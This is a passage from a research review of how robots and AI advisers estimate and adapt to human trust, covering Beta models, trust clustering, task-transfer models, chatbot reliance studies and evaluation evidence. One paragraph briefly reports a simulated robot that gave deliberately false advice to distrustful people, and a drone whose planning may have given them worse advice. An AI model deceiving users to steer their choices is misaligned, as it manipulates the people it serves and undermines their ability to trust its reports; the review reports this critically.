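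Meaningful consent would have to cover both what the system records and what it does with its estimate of trust. A driver might accept a camera that checks for drowsiness but object if the car used the same pictures to decide how much evidence to show. Employees may also find it hard to refuse a system that their manager has chosen.

Telling people about the monitoring could change the behaviour used to estimate their trust. Drivers who know that the system uses looking away as a sign of trust may watch the road more, or look away to stop the warnings. An estimator trained on people who didn't know how it worked would need to be tested again on people who do.

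## How do models handle different people, tasks and teammates?

Most models of trust describe one person's trust in one machine as a single number that changes with the machine's record. But two people can react very differently to the same record, and someone may trust a robot to carry a bottle but not to cross a crowded room. People also hear about machines from colleagues, so their trust can change even when they haven't used the machine.

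### Steady updaters, oscillators and disbelievers

Guo and Yang found that their Beta model tracked trust closely for most of the 39 drone supervisors but failed badly for some, and that four people reported almost no trust throughout. They sorted the participants using k-means clustering, which starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

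Two numbers described each person: the model's error (RMSE) for that person, and the average logarithm of their trust ratings. Logarithms stretch the bottom of the scale. A fall in trust from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the natural logarithm by 0.12, while an equal fall from 0.11 to 0.01 changes it by 2.4, so people who report almost no trust stand far apart from everyone else. Guo and Yang stopped adding groups when another one no longer made the members of each group much more alike. That left three:

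- "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust follows the detector's record and settles with experience;
- "oscillators", whose trust keeps swinging widely;
- "disbelievers", whose trust stays low whatever the detector does.

The finding that the Beta model predicts oscillators badly is partly circular, because the model's error helped to define the groups. Someone whose trust drifted for reasons unrelated to the detector, such as tiredness, could be grouped with someone who overreacted to every alert. K-means also divides any data into the number of groups requested, even if people differ only in degree.

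*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) later found the same three groups in an experiment where 45 people searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone. Before each house, participants chose whether to send in an armoured robotic vehicle, which took about 10 seconds, or enter directly, which lost them 5 points of health if there was a threat. They rated their trust after every house. The researchers used the Beta model and the same two clustering features as Guo and Yang, so the result shows that the method gives similar groups in a new task, but it is weaker evidence that people naturally come in three types.

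The drone's planning may also have affected who became a disbeliever. It was based on the assumption that people who distrust advice do the opposite. The same assumption led the simulated robot in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* to give false advice. The drone's bonus for gaining trust favoured honest advice, but people with low trust may still have received worse advice than others, which would have kept their trust low.

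Bhat and colleagues measured eight traits before the task and suggest that such traits could help predict a new person's group, but they didn't test any predictions. Disbelievers expected less of automation than either of the other groups (p = 0.005 and p = 0.023) and were less extroverted than oscillators (p = 0.009). The three groups also differed in agreeableness, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). With eight traits, a simple correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.00625 for the comparison across all three groups, and only expectations of automation would meet it (p = 0.006). Oscillators also reported more frustration than Bayesian decision makers, but they reported it after the task, so it can't help predict their group in advance and may have resulted from their swings in trust.

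A person's attitude to machines seems a more promising clue to their trust than their general personality. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), optimistic participants accepted single errors as a normal part of working with a robot and were largely indifferent to its apologies. Pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the robot correct itself. The participants were students in a laboratory, so the pattern may differ among people who use robots at work.

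### Adapting a population model to a newcomer

A new user has no history, so Guo and Yang's model begins with the two starting values and two weights that best fitted each earlier participant. The spread of these values gives a prior, which is how probable each value is before the newcomer has rated anything. After each of the newcomer's ratings, the method chooses the values that maximise

log probability of the values under the prior + sum of the log probabilities of the newcomer's ratings

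The prior contributes one term however long the session lasts, while every rating adds another. The newcomer's own ratings therefore gradually outweigh the population.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that earlier participants' failure weights average 50, with a standard deviation of 15. The newcomer's first few ratings point to a weight of 100, with a standard error of 30. If both follow normal distributions, the newcomer's ratings receive a share of

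15² ÷ (15² + 30²) = 0.2

and the estimate is 60. When more ratings have reduced the standard error to 10, their share rises to 0.69 and the estimate to about 85.

The opening ratings seem to matter most for unusual people. When Guo and Yang asked for five opening ratings instead of ten, the average error hardly changed, but the standard deviation of the error across participants rose from 0.053 to 0.079.

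Guo and Yang had too few participants to learn which values go together, so they treated the four values as independent. As a result, the prior gives disbelievers too low a probability. Suppose the same 10% of people start with very low trust and gain almost nothing from a success. A prior that treats the values as independent gives this combination a probability of only 1%, instead of 10%.

Disbelievers also need extreme weights. For trust to settle at 0.05 with a 90% reliable detector, a failure must count about 170 times as much as a success. Once the model has such weights, its error is usually small, because low, flat trust is easy to predict. But in the model, the person's low trust comes from the detector's occasional failures, so a flawless detector would eventually gain their trust. That may be quite wrong for someone who distrusts all automation.

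The Beta model estimates oscillators' trust poorly. It adjusts its estimates less as a person gains experience, so if someone's trust still swings widely after 80 trials, the model can do little more than estimate the average. A robot could ask oscillators for ratings more often, but they are already more frustrated than other users.

Bhat and colleagues suggest using different models for different groups. Williams and colleagues did this for 51 people who supervised a formation of search robots. Their model has one linear rule for when the robots find survivors faster than expected and another for when they find them more slowly. The researchers grouped people by how strongly trust carried over from one moment to the next under each rule:

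| Group | Share of people | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59% | Trust carries over about equally under both rules |
| Pessimistic | 33% | Quick to lose trust, slow to gain it |
| Optimistic | 8% | Quick to gain trust, slow to lose it |

These groups differ from Guo and Yang's. An oscillator and a disbeliever might both be pessimistic here, because the clustering used neither the size of the model's error nor the average level of trust. The labels also need some caution, because in both rules fitted to the pessimistic group, finding survivors faster slightly lowers trust, which looks more like noise than a real psychological effect.

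Each person completed two full sessions. Williams and colleagues fitted models to the first and tested them on the second, comparing the largest squared error for each type of model. Personal models did better than one model for everyone, but separate models for pessimistic and optimistic people did better still. The researchers suggest that people reacted differently in the second session, so the personal models had learned peculiarities of the first. Group size may also have helped, because the largest error among the few optimistic people will usually be smaller than the largest among all participants.

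A group model may be more practical even if it is no more accurate, because a robot may need fewer ratings to choose between three groups than to fit a personal model.

### Trust as a function over tasks

A robot's success at one job is better evidence of its ability at similar jobs than at different ones. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) measured how far trust carries over between tasks. Thirty-two people watched a real robot pick up household objects or move around a room, and watched a car in virtual reality park or drive through traffic.

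Participants first sorted the 12 tasks in each setting by type and difficulty. They then saw two demonstrations of the same type and difficulty, either both successful or both failed. Before and after the demonstrations, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot on three other tasks.

In the household setting, participants' trust in a task of the same type ended up 0.28 points from their trust in the task they had just seen. For a task of the other type, the gap was 1.78 points. Trust in the other type also changed, but less.

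Task difficulty also affected how trust carried over between tasks. After participants saw the car succeed, their trust in easier driving tasks differed by 1.25 points from their trust in the demonstrated task, compared with 2.43 points for harder tasks. The effect of seeing a failure seemed to carry over more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones, but this result was less certain.

Scores on a standard questionnaire about trust in the robot as a whole also missed much of this variation. They correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks like the demonstrated ones, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in the other type of task.

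Soh and colleagues therefore model trust as a function that gives a level of trust for every task. One version uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Each task has a hidden score for how capable the person thinks the robot is at it, and similar tasks have strongly correlated scores:

similarity = exp(−squared distance between the tasks)

The distances come from a map of tasks that the model learns from people's ratings and from the words in each task's description. The similarity is 1 for identical tasks and close to 0 for very different ones. Trust is the probability that the robot will succeed:

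trust = Φ(average score ÷ √(1 + variance of the score))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 for zero. The 1 under the square root allows for chance in the outcome and is an invented value here.

Suppose that every score starts with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so trust in every task is 0.50. The robot then picks up a bottle. Bayes' rule, with the result approximated by a normal distribution, gives every task

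new average score ≈ 0.56 × similarity to the bottle task

new variance ≈ 1 − 0.32 × similarity²

If the robot drops the bottle instead, the average score becomes negative by the same amount.

| Task | Similarity to the bottle task | Trust after a success | Trust after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the bottle | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Pick up a can | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Drive to the door | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

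Success carries over better to easier tasks than to harder ones. A lower starting score for hard tasks can explain this difference, which similarity alone cannot because it is the same in both directions. Suppose picking up a glass has a similarity of 0.8 to the bottle task but starts with an average score of −1, which makes trust 0.24. A success with the bottle raises trust in the glass task only to 0.34. A success with the glass raises trust in the bottle task from 0.50 to 0.71, because success at the harder task is more surprising and so changes the scores more. Soh and colleagues tried setting starting scores directly, but got better predictions by giving the model a few imaginary past successes and failures.

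### Gaussian processes against neural networks

In the Gaussian process model, people update their trust by Bayes' rule, which real people may not do. Soh and colleagues also trained a recurrent neural network, which learns its own rule for updating. It compresses everything the person has seen into a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a matching one for the task, adds the products and converts the sum into trust. A hybrid model uses the Gaussian process but adds a small network that corrects each update.

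The researchers tested the models on people left out of the training data and separately on tasks left out. The table gives the average absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Gaussian process with imaginary past experience | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
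| Gaussian process without it | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Linear model with a single trust level | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Trust that never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in every column, but its margins were small. For new people in the household setting, it was off by almost one point on the seven-point scale, while the linear model was off by about 1.1. The neural network did no better than the best Gaussian process at household tasks, perhaps because 32 people provide little data for learning an update rule from scratch.

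The new tasks were also very similar to the old ones. When the researchers left out one parking manoeuvre, for example, the other five stayed in the training data. Both demonstrations always had the same outcome, so the researchers could not use the data to learn how people weigh a success against a failure, which is what most models of changing trust mainly describe.

The model could generalise to some extent from task descriptions. After a robot avoided obstacles successfully but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted trust of 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana", but also 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". The map is based on word lists that record which words have similar uses, not which tasks are physically possible. Soh and colleagues suggest using more informative descriptions, which the same equations could use.

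People carry over more than their beliefs about a machine's skill from one task to another. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) asked 400 people online to either let a drone choose its own destination or spend points to steer it. The drone first searched for targets in different kinds of weather, and participants could learn how capable it was and how willing it was to take risks. They then made the same choice for mapping, which required the same skill but different priorities, and for firefighting, which involved similar risks but a different skill.

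People's judgements of the drone's ability and of its intentions carried over separately. Both affected whether people handed over control, and overall trust did not determine the decision. For example, someone might think a drone flies superbly but takes too many risks, and so let it map a field but not fight a fire. Soh and colleagues' function covers only judgements of ability. A second function for intentions would be a natural addition, but the robot would then need evidence that separates the two judgements, since doubts about either could lead someone to refuse it control.

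### Learning from a teammate

Two drone supervisors who swap drones can each know something about a machine that the other is flying. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extend the Beta model to such teams. TIP stands for "trust inference and propagation". After a person uses a drone, alpha grows with its share of correct answers and beta with its share of mistakes, as in the original model. When a teammate reports their trust in a drone, the person compares it with their own. If the teammate's trust is higher,

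increase in alpha = report weight × trust in the teammate × (teammate's trust − own trust)

If it is lower, beta increases by the same kind of product, with its own weight and with the difference reversed.

Suppose a supervisor's alpha is 60 and her beta is 40, so her trust in the drone is 0.60. Her teammate reports a trust of 0.90, which is 0.3 higher than hers. If her trust in the teammate is 0.8 and the report weight is 50, alpha rises by 50 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 12, and her trust in the drone becomes 72 ÷ 112 ≈ 0.64. If her trust in the teammate were only 0.2, alpha would rise by 3 and her trust in the drone would be 0.61.

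The rule has some odd consequences. If the teammate also reports 0.60, nothing changes, although independent agreement ought to make her more certain. With a large enough weight, her trust could rise above the 0.90 her teammate reported. The rule can also count the same experience twice, because she may tell her teammate about a drone's bad session and later hear back a low rating that partly reflects what she said.

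To test the model, Guo and colleagues had 15 pairs of people look for threats with two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. Each pair completed 15 sessions of ten locations, with three seconds per location. The researchers assigned the drones at random before each session and afterwards showed each person how many correct choices they and their drone had made. Participants rated the drone they had used and sent that rating to their teammate. Then they rated the other drone and the teammate.

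| Model | RMSE, 90% accurate drone | RMSE, 60% accurate drone |
|---|---|---|
| Own experience and teammate's reports | 0.057 | 0.082 |
| Own experience only | 0.085 | 0.107 |

Both differences were significant (p < 0.001), but the errors measure how well each model fits the same ratings used to set its values. For each person and drone, TIP has six adjustable values and the simpler model has four, with only 16 ratings to fit. TIP becomes the simpler model when both report weights are zero, so it could hardly fit worse. The procedure also encouraged people to respond to reports, since they rated the other drone just after seeing their teammate's number. The results suggest that reports influenced trust, but a test on later sessions would better show how much TIP improves prediction.

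Guo and colleagues assume that teammates report their trust truthfully and as a single number. Participants shared a bonus for team performance, so they had little reason to lie. Real colleagues are more likely to comment on particular tasks, for example by saying that a drone misses people in the shade. Soh and colleagues' function would fit such comments better than a single number would.

Simulation is another way to study larger teams. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) recommends simulating many different individuals and letting patterns of trust emerge from their interactions. It also notes that modellers usually choose settings because they seem plausible, without checking that the simulation reproduces effects measured in experiments.

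### Long-term use and machines that change

There is still little evidence on long-term use. Williams and colleagues' participants seem to have changed how they reacted between two sessions separated by only 30 seconds of rest. A model fitted to a user's first day may therefore be out of date by the end of the first month, but the experiment was far too short to show whether reactions eventually settle. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) argues for models of repeated use that vary both over time and between people. It cites research suggesting that trust responds to how outcomes compare with expectations, not just to the outcomes themselves. The Gaussian process already has this property, as the surprising success with the glass shows.

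Machines also change, and users may not notice. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting an AI system after an update made it worse. *Not someone, but something* (2025), an opinion article about medical AI that keeps learning from new data, argues that trust erodes when a system changes without notice. Both could be true if people miss the change at first, then lose trust after several unexplained errors. The period before they lose trust is more dangerous, because they are relying on abilities the system no longer has.

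A trust model could treat a software update as a change of task. Soh and colleagues note that their function can use features of the robot as well as the task, although they did not test this. Suppose picking up a bottle with the new software has a similarity of 0.6 to picking it up with the old software. One success before the update then makes trust 0.60 afterwards instead of 0.67, and new outcomes soon count for more than old ones.

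That calculation assumes the user knows about the update. Someone who doesn't know would still treat the two versions as the same machine, so the trust model also needs to record what the user has been told. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites a study by Pareek and colleagues in which even a simple notice that a model had changed helped repair trust after failures. But such a notice could also mislead, since people often assume that an update is an improvement.

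## Do these models work for AI advisers and chatbots?

Chatbots differ from robots and detectors in several ways, each of which conflicts with an assumption in the trust models built for those machines. People can see at once that a robot arm has dropped a glass, but they may never learn that a chatbot's answer about a tax rule was wrong. Chatbots also handle almost any kind of task, word their answers persuasively and may change when a developer updates them.

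### When errors go unnoticed

Guo and Yang's Beta model assumes that people find out immediately whether the machine was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people don't find out immediately. In their first two experiments, 251 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots).

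The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. It argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had been unsure about. Students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, while those in the second did not. The table shows the share of students who adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

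| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Students who saw the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Jones and colleagues calculated that about 40% of students in the first experiment would have switched by chance. The chatbot's record made a large difference with feedback but almost none without it. A Beta model that used the true record would therefore badly mispredict trust in the group without feedback. With the drone supervisor's starting values and weights, for example, the model would raise its trust estimate from 0.60 to 0.78 after four successes and lower it to 0.20 after four failures.

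In a third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. The final question was one they had answered correctly and confidently, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer to it. With feedback, the chatbot persuaded 67% of students if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

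Students' reliance was high from the first conversation and fell when they saw evidence of errors, so a model that starts with low trust and builds it up would not fit them. But their choices may not fully reflect their trust. Students without feedback followed the always-wrong and always-right chatbots about equally often at the end, yet they rated the always-wrong one as being wrong somewhat more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

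A model could wait to update its trust estimate until the person learns the outcome, but a chatbot seldom has data on when that happens. It usually has no data on whether its answer was right either, so there may be no record of successes and failures to put into the model.

### Many tasks, persuasive wording and silent updates

A model with a single level of trust assumes that success at one task is equally good evidence about every other task. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) points out that the performance of language models varies by task, by prompt and over time. Soh and colleagues' function, which gives a separate level of trust for each task, would suit a chatbot better. However, a user can move from grammar to investment advice mid-conversation, so the trust model would have to identify each new task.

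According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), most studies have used one kind of task. Its experiment used three: correcting grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The 240 participants completed ten trials of each. In every trial they chose whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

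*The Belief Update Gate* reanalyses these ratings and compares them with a formula:

expected accuracy = (S × initial belief + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

This is the Beta model with both weights set to 1, and S is the starting value of alpha + beta. If S is 10 and a person initially expects 70% accuracy, one failure should lower the expectation to about 64%. On average, ratings moved only about half as far as the formula predicts. But 67.3% of them did not move at all, and the rest moved by about the predicted amount. A model with small, steady steps would match the average but few of the individual ratings. Some people may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider.

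Models whose only inputs are successes and failures also leave out any effect of wording. In a 2025 study called Rel-A.I., 50 people read the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on the hidden remainder or look up the answer themselves. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reproduces the results. The AI's wording affected reliance far more than whether the subject was college mathematics or law. For college mathematics, people relied on the AI 90.1% of the time when it sounded certain, 58.5% when moderately certain and 14.6% when unsure. The figures for law were 83.3%, 49.6% and 7.3%.

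Conversation can add to this effect. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, 42% of students adopted a wrong answer when the chatbot discussed it with them, compared with 17% when the chatbot only stated it. The students who had the discussion may have found the arguments convincing without trusting the chatbot any more than the others did, so a model would need to separate the strength of an argument from trust in its source.

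Chatbot answers can also sound well supported without giving users a source to check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined real chatbot conversations. Among answers that users could have checked, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot without telling users, which breaks the assumption that reliability stays constant. A chatbot's behaviour can also drift within one conversation. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people chatted freely with two chatbots for ten minutes each. Some saw a diagram of the chatbot's traits, updated after every message, which helped them judge the drift. Participants answered questions about trust only before the first conversation and after the second,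 so the study cannot show how trust followed the drift from turn to turn.

### A hidden Markov model of reliance on advice

When people do learn the outcome promptly, a model can use their choices as well as the AI's record. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, built a hidden Markov model with three levels of trust. It has three rules, each a form of logistic regression:

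- initial trust depends on the person's background, such as age, education and familiarity with AI, and on the first task;
- later trust depends on the previous level of trust, the current task and what happened in the last one;
- the probability of accepting the AI's recommendation depends on current trust, the current task and what happened in the last one.

"What happened" has four possible values, because the person either accepted or rejected the recommendation, which was either right or wrong. The method predicts the next choice by finding the single most probable sequence of past trust levels and continuing from there, so it discards the uncertainty that a belief would keep.

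Li and colleagues fitted the model to data from 245 people recruited online. Participants read 20 short profiles and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a machine-learning model that was right for 15 of them. They earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost either 5 or 20 points for a wrong one, depending on their group. They learned the correct answer after each decision.

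The researchers compared their hidden Markov model with five others. Three were general machine-learning methods that did not include trust. A fourth assumed that people estimate the AI's accuracy from its record and weigh the likely gains and losses. The fifth was a linear trust equation adapted from Hu and colleagues. The hidden Markov model predicted individual choices best in tests on people left out of the training data. These predictions were scored by macro-F1, which weights acceptances and rejections equally, so a model cannot score well by always predicting acceptance. The linear equation sometimes did as well at predicting what share of people would accept each recommendation, but it was significantly worse at predicting individual choices.

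Predictions became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the last outcome from either the trust rule or the decision rule. Chatbots often lack information about the last outcome, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not work without immediate feedback.

It is also unclear how closely the hidden state corresponds to trust. The researchers labelled the three levels low, medium and high according to how often people accepted advice at each, without checking them against trust ratings. Some of the fitted changes look reasonable. People at the high level were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice. But people at the low level were also more likely to stay there after accepting correct advice, by 19 points, which is hard to explain if the state is trust.

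Participants also saw the recommendation before answering, so someone who would have chosen the same answer anyway counted as accepting the advice.

### Explanations and pauses that depend on trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) avoided this problem in *Adjust for Trust* by asking people for their own answers first. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could then change their answer. After seeing the correct answer, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task.

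Some participants were graduates answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. The AI was simulated and was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. The researchers analysed the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

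The AI then adapted to the last trust rating. The ranges in the table cover both versions of the science task and the medical task. The two delays apply only to the science task with the better-calibrated AI.

| Last trust rating | What the AI did | Result at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Explained why its answer might be right | 13–31% less under-reliance, 10–19% better accuracy |
| 9–10 | Gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong | 10–23% less over-reliance, 8–20% better accuracy |
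| 0–4 | Displayed "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds | Little benefit |
| 9–10 | Made the person wait 10 seconds before deciding | Less over-reliance and better accuracy |

Explanations generally helped less when the AI gave them every time, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. This comparison with constant explanations is better evidence for adapting to trust than a comparison with no explanations. But no group received the same number of explanations at random moments, so some of the benefit may have come from giving explanations only occasionally. Supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, which may have encouraged people to think again.

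The comparisons at particular trust levels have another weakness. Although the researchers assigned people to groups at random, an explanation can change later trust ratings, so the people who reported low trust in one group may have differed from those who did so in another. This problem does not affect the comparison across all disagreements, in which the counter-explanations still helped in most settings, but by less.

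Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the science task with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group. The model wrote ten lines of reasoning for each question and chose the most common answer. When trust was low, it showed a line of reasoning that supported this answer. When trust was high, it showed one that led to the other answer, if it had written one.

| When the person and the model disagreed | No adaptation | Adaptation to trust |
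|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In all these experiments, people told the AI how much they trusted it. The researchers also tried to estimate trust without asking, using the earlier answers. One of their five methods was a moving average of the AI's successes and failures, much like the first-order linear models for robots. Another used regression to predict the change in trust after each problem. In 30 test sessions, the estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with reported trust (0.25 to 0.51). Giving more weight to outcomes when the AI had been confident did not improve the moving average.

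None of the five methods had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either low or high trust. A method would score 0.5 if, for example, it detected half of the low-trust moments and half of its detections were wrong. An AI that relied on such estimates would often explain itself at the wrong moment, so the benefits in the tables might shrink or disappear.

### Estimating trust from conversations with people

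The content of a conversation might provide better clues to a user's trust than a list of right and wrong answers. Biswas and Lin used a language model to label users' replies in their chatbot records as accepting, checking or challenging the previous answer. Of 368,644 replies to answers that users could have checked, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer.

If these replies reflected a hidden level of trust that changed slowly, a user who challenged one answer should be more likely to challenge the next. Biswas and Lin found that this link was much weaker once they separated it from differences between whole conversations, which produced much of the pattern in the records. A trust estimator that treated every challenge as a lasting fall in trust would probably lower its estimate too much.

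The records also show only what users typed, so someone who looks up an answer without saying so and then carries on counts as accepting it. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels in a sample, but these figures do not show how many checking or challenging replies the language model missed.

Mouse and keyboard activity can provide some of the missing information. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used the answers in a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. People who let more of the errors into their final work tended to skip the instructions, copy and paste often, and return to the chatbot's text repeatedly. Those who let in fewer errors tended to read the task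 carefully first and move around the page more precisely.

Some people with high overreliance asked the chatbot a doubtful follow-up question and then accepted the false information. Biswas and Lin's method would label such a question as checking, so people who check do not always reject false information. The study measured overreliance, not trust, and time limits may have encouraged copying. Liu and colleagues present their patterns as a step towards detecting overreliance during use, but they have not yet tested such detection.

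Few closed-loop trials have tested language models with real people. Srinivasan and Thomason ran one with LLaMA. In another, *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026), 15 people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks over a total of 144 steps. Neither system inferred trust from the conversation itself.

In the CRiDiT trial, participants accepted or rejected each of the chatbot's answers and gave four ratings each time. The system combined these into an estimate of trust from 0 to 1, with about 85% of the weight on the decision to accept or reject. It then subtracted an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness. If the difference exceeded a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the system displayed a warning or encouragement and could also instruct the chatbot to explain or correct its answer.

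A hidden human operator planted flaws and judged the evidence about the chatbot's trustworthiness, so the loop was not fully automatic. The trustworthiness estimate began at 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test that had little to do with the tasks. As a result, the system classified every participant as undertrusting before they had asked anything.

In 16 of 25 cases where estimated trustworthiness fell, the person's estimated trust did not change. When the system judged that someone trusted the chatbot too much and showed only a warning to check the output carefully, estimated trust did not change in 21 of 26 cases. Extra explanations were meant to reduce overtrust, but estimated trust rose after them in three of four such cases.

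Corrections reduced the gap in all six cases of overtrust, but the operator counted a correction as evidence that the chatbot was trustworthy, which reduced the gap even if the person's trust did not change. Ding and colleagues had no control group and set out to find faults in their design, not to show that it improves decisions.

### Simulated users and AI judges

Testing chatbots with people is slow, so some researchers use language models to play the users or to judge their trust. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) does both. A language model receives a description of the user, the situation and the conversation so far, and rates how much the user would trust the AI. It does not see later turns, so in principle it could rate trust during the conversation.

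The ratings cover more than trust as Lee and See define it, including how attached the user is to the system and how much faith they have in its future abilities. Other language models play the users, so there are no human ratings to check the judge's scores against, and those scores could be consistent and plausible but still wrong about people.

*Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) describes a pilot study in which a language model read five written conversations between a professor and a student. After each one, it assessed how their trust in each other was changing and suggested ways to strengthen it. A model that can track trust between people may not be able to detect when someone trusts a chatbot too much.

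*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors* tries to identify the language model whose expectations of trustworthiness are most like people's, and considers using that model in place of a large group of human participants.

Wang and Hu's results are a reason for caution. They gave language models the questions from Rel-A.I. and the same choice as its human participants, to rely on the answer given or look it up. One small model always looked it up. Another relied on the answer at least 66% of the time even when the wording expressed uncertainty, whereas people did so at most 15% of the time.

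The best model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by an average of 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject makes no difference gave an error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points. The largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters, and a more capable one might imitate people better. But a designer who used any of these models to decide which warnings or explanations people need could easily choose the wrong ones.

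## How strong is the evidence that the estimates are right and useful?

In 2026, Vinanzi and colleagues published a systematic review of the models that robots use to reason about trust. They searched three databases for work from 2013 to 2023 and found 1,916 records, including duplicates. They kept 101 papers, each of which described a mathematical model of trust and tested it in an experiment.

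Of these papers, 55 used computer simulations, 30 used physical robots or vehicles, 8 used what the review calls online experiments, and 8 combined settings. These figures don't show how many studies involved people. Some simulations were pure calculations with inputs the researchers chose by hand, but Vinanzi and colleagues also count OPTIMo, in which people supervised a simulated drone. They count Guo and Yang's drone experiment as online, although participants had to come in to use a joystick. Most of the physical robots stayed in laboratories, but Hsieh and colleagues collected trust data from people in a Tesla on a real road.

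Of the 101 papers, 50 model a robot's own trust in a person or another robot. Ten of those also model trust in the robot, so only about 61 papers bear on whether a machine can estimate how much others trust it. The selection also leaves out explainable AI research and any models that researchers fitted to trust ratings but never tested in a second study, so it covers few of the AI advisers that people now use.

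Most of the papers measured how well the system did its task. Researchers who studied people's trust in a robot usually measured it with questionnaires, either after each condition or after each round of interaction. About a quarter of the papers used the trust value their own model computed as a measure, mainly for a robot's trust in someone else. Researchers can use such a value to see how a model behaves, but not to check whether the model is right about a person.

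Vinanzi and colleagues recommend shared datasets, measures and experimental protocols, open code, more tests in real settings, and models that combine several mathematical methods. Shared datasets seem the most urgent. Without them, nobody can tell whether an RMSE of 0.07 in a drone task is better than 0.13 in a satellite task, because trust may have varied less among the drone supervisors.

### Are trust ratings a sound yardstick?

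Researchers usually score an estimate against the person's own ratings, so the score means little if the ratings reflect something other than trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) examined whether people distinguish trust from related judgements. They showed 418 people in the UK 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI system's prediction of whether the lesion was cancerous. Participants used sliders to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93.

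People may base their trust almost entirely on how accurate they think the AI is, or they may have treated three similar sliders as one question, especially since the best judges of accuracy could earn a bonus. In either case, a model that reproduces such ratings may be estimating perceived accuracy, which is only part of trust as Lee and See define it. Researchers could test whether people distinguish the two by giving the AI's mistakes worse consequences without changing its accuracy, then checking whether trust ratings change while accuracy ratings stay the same.

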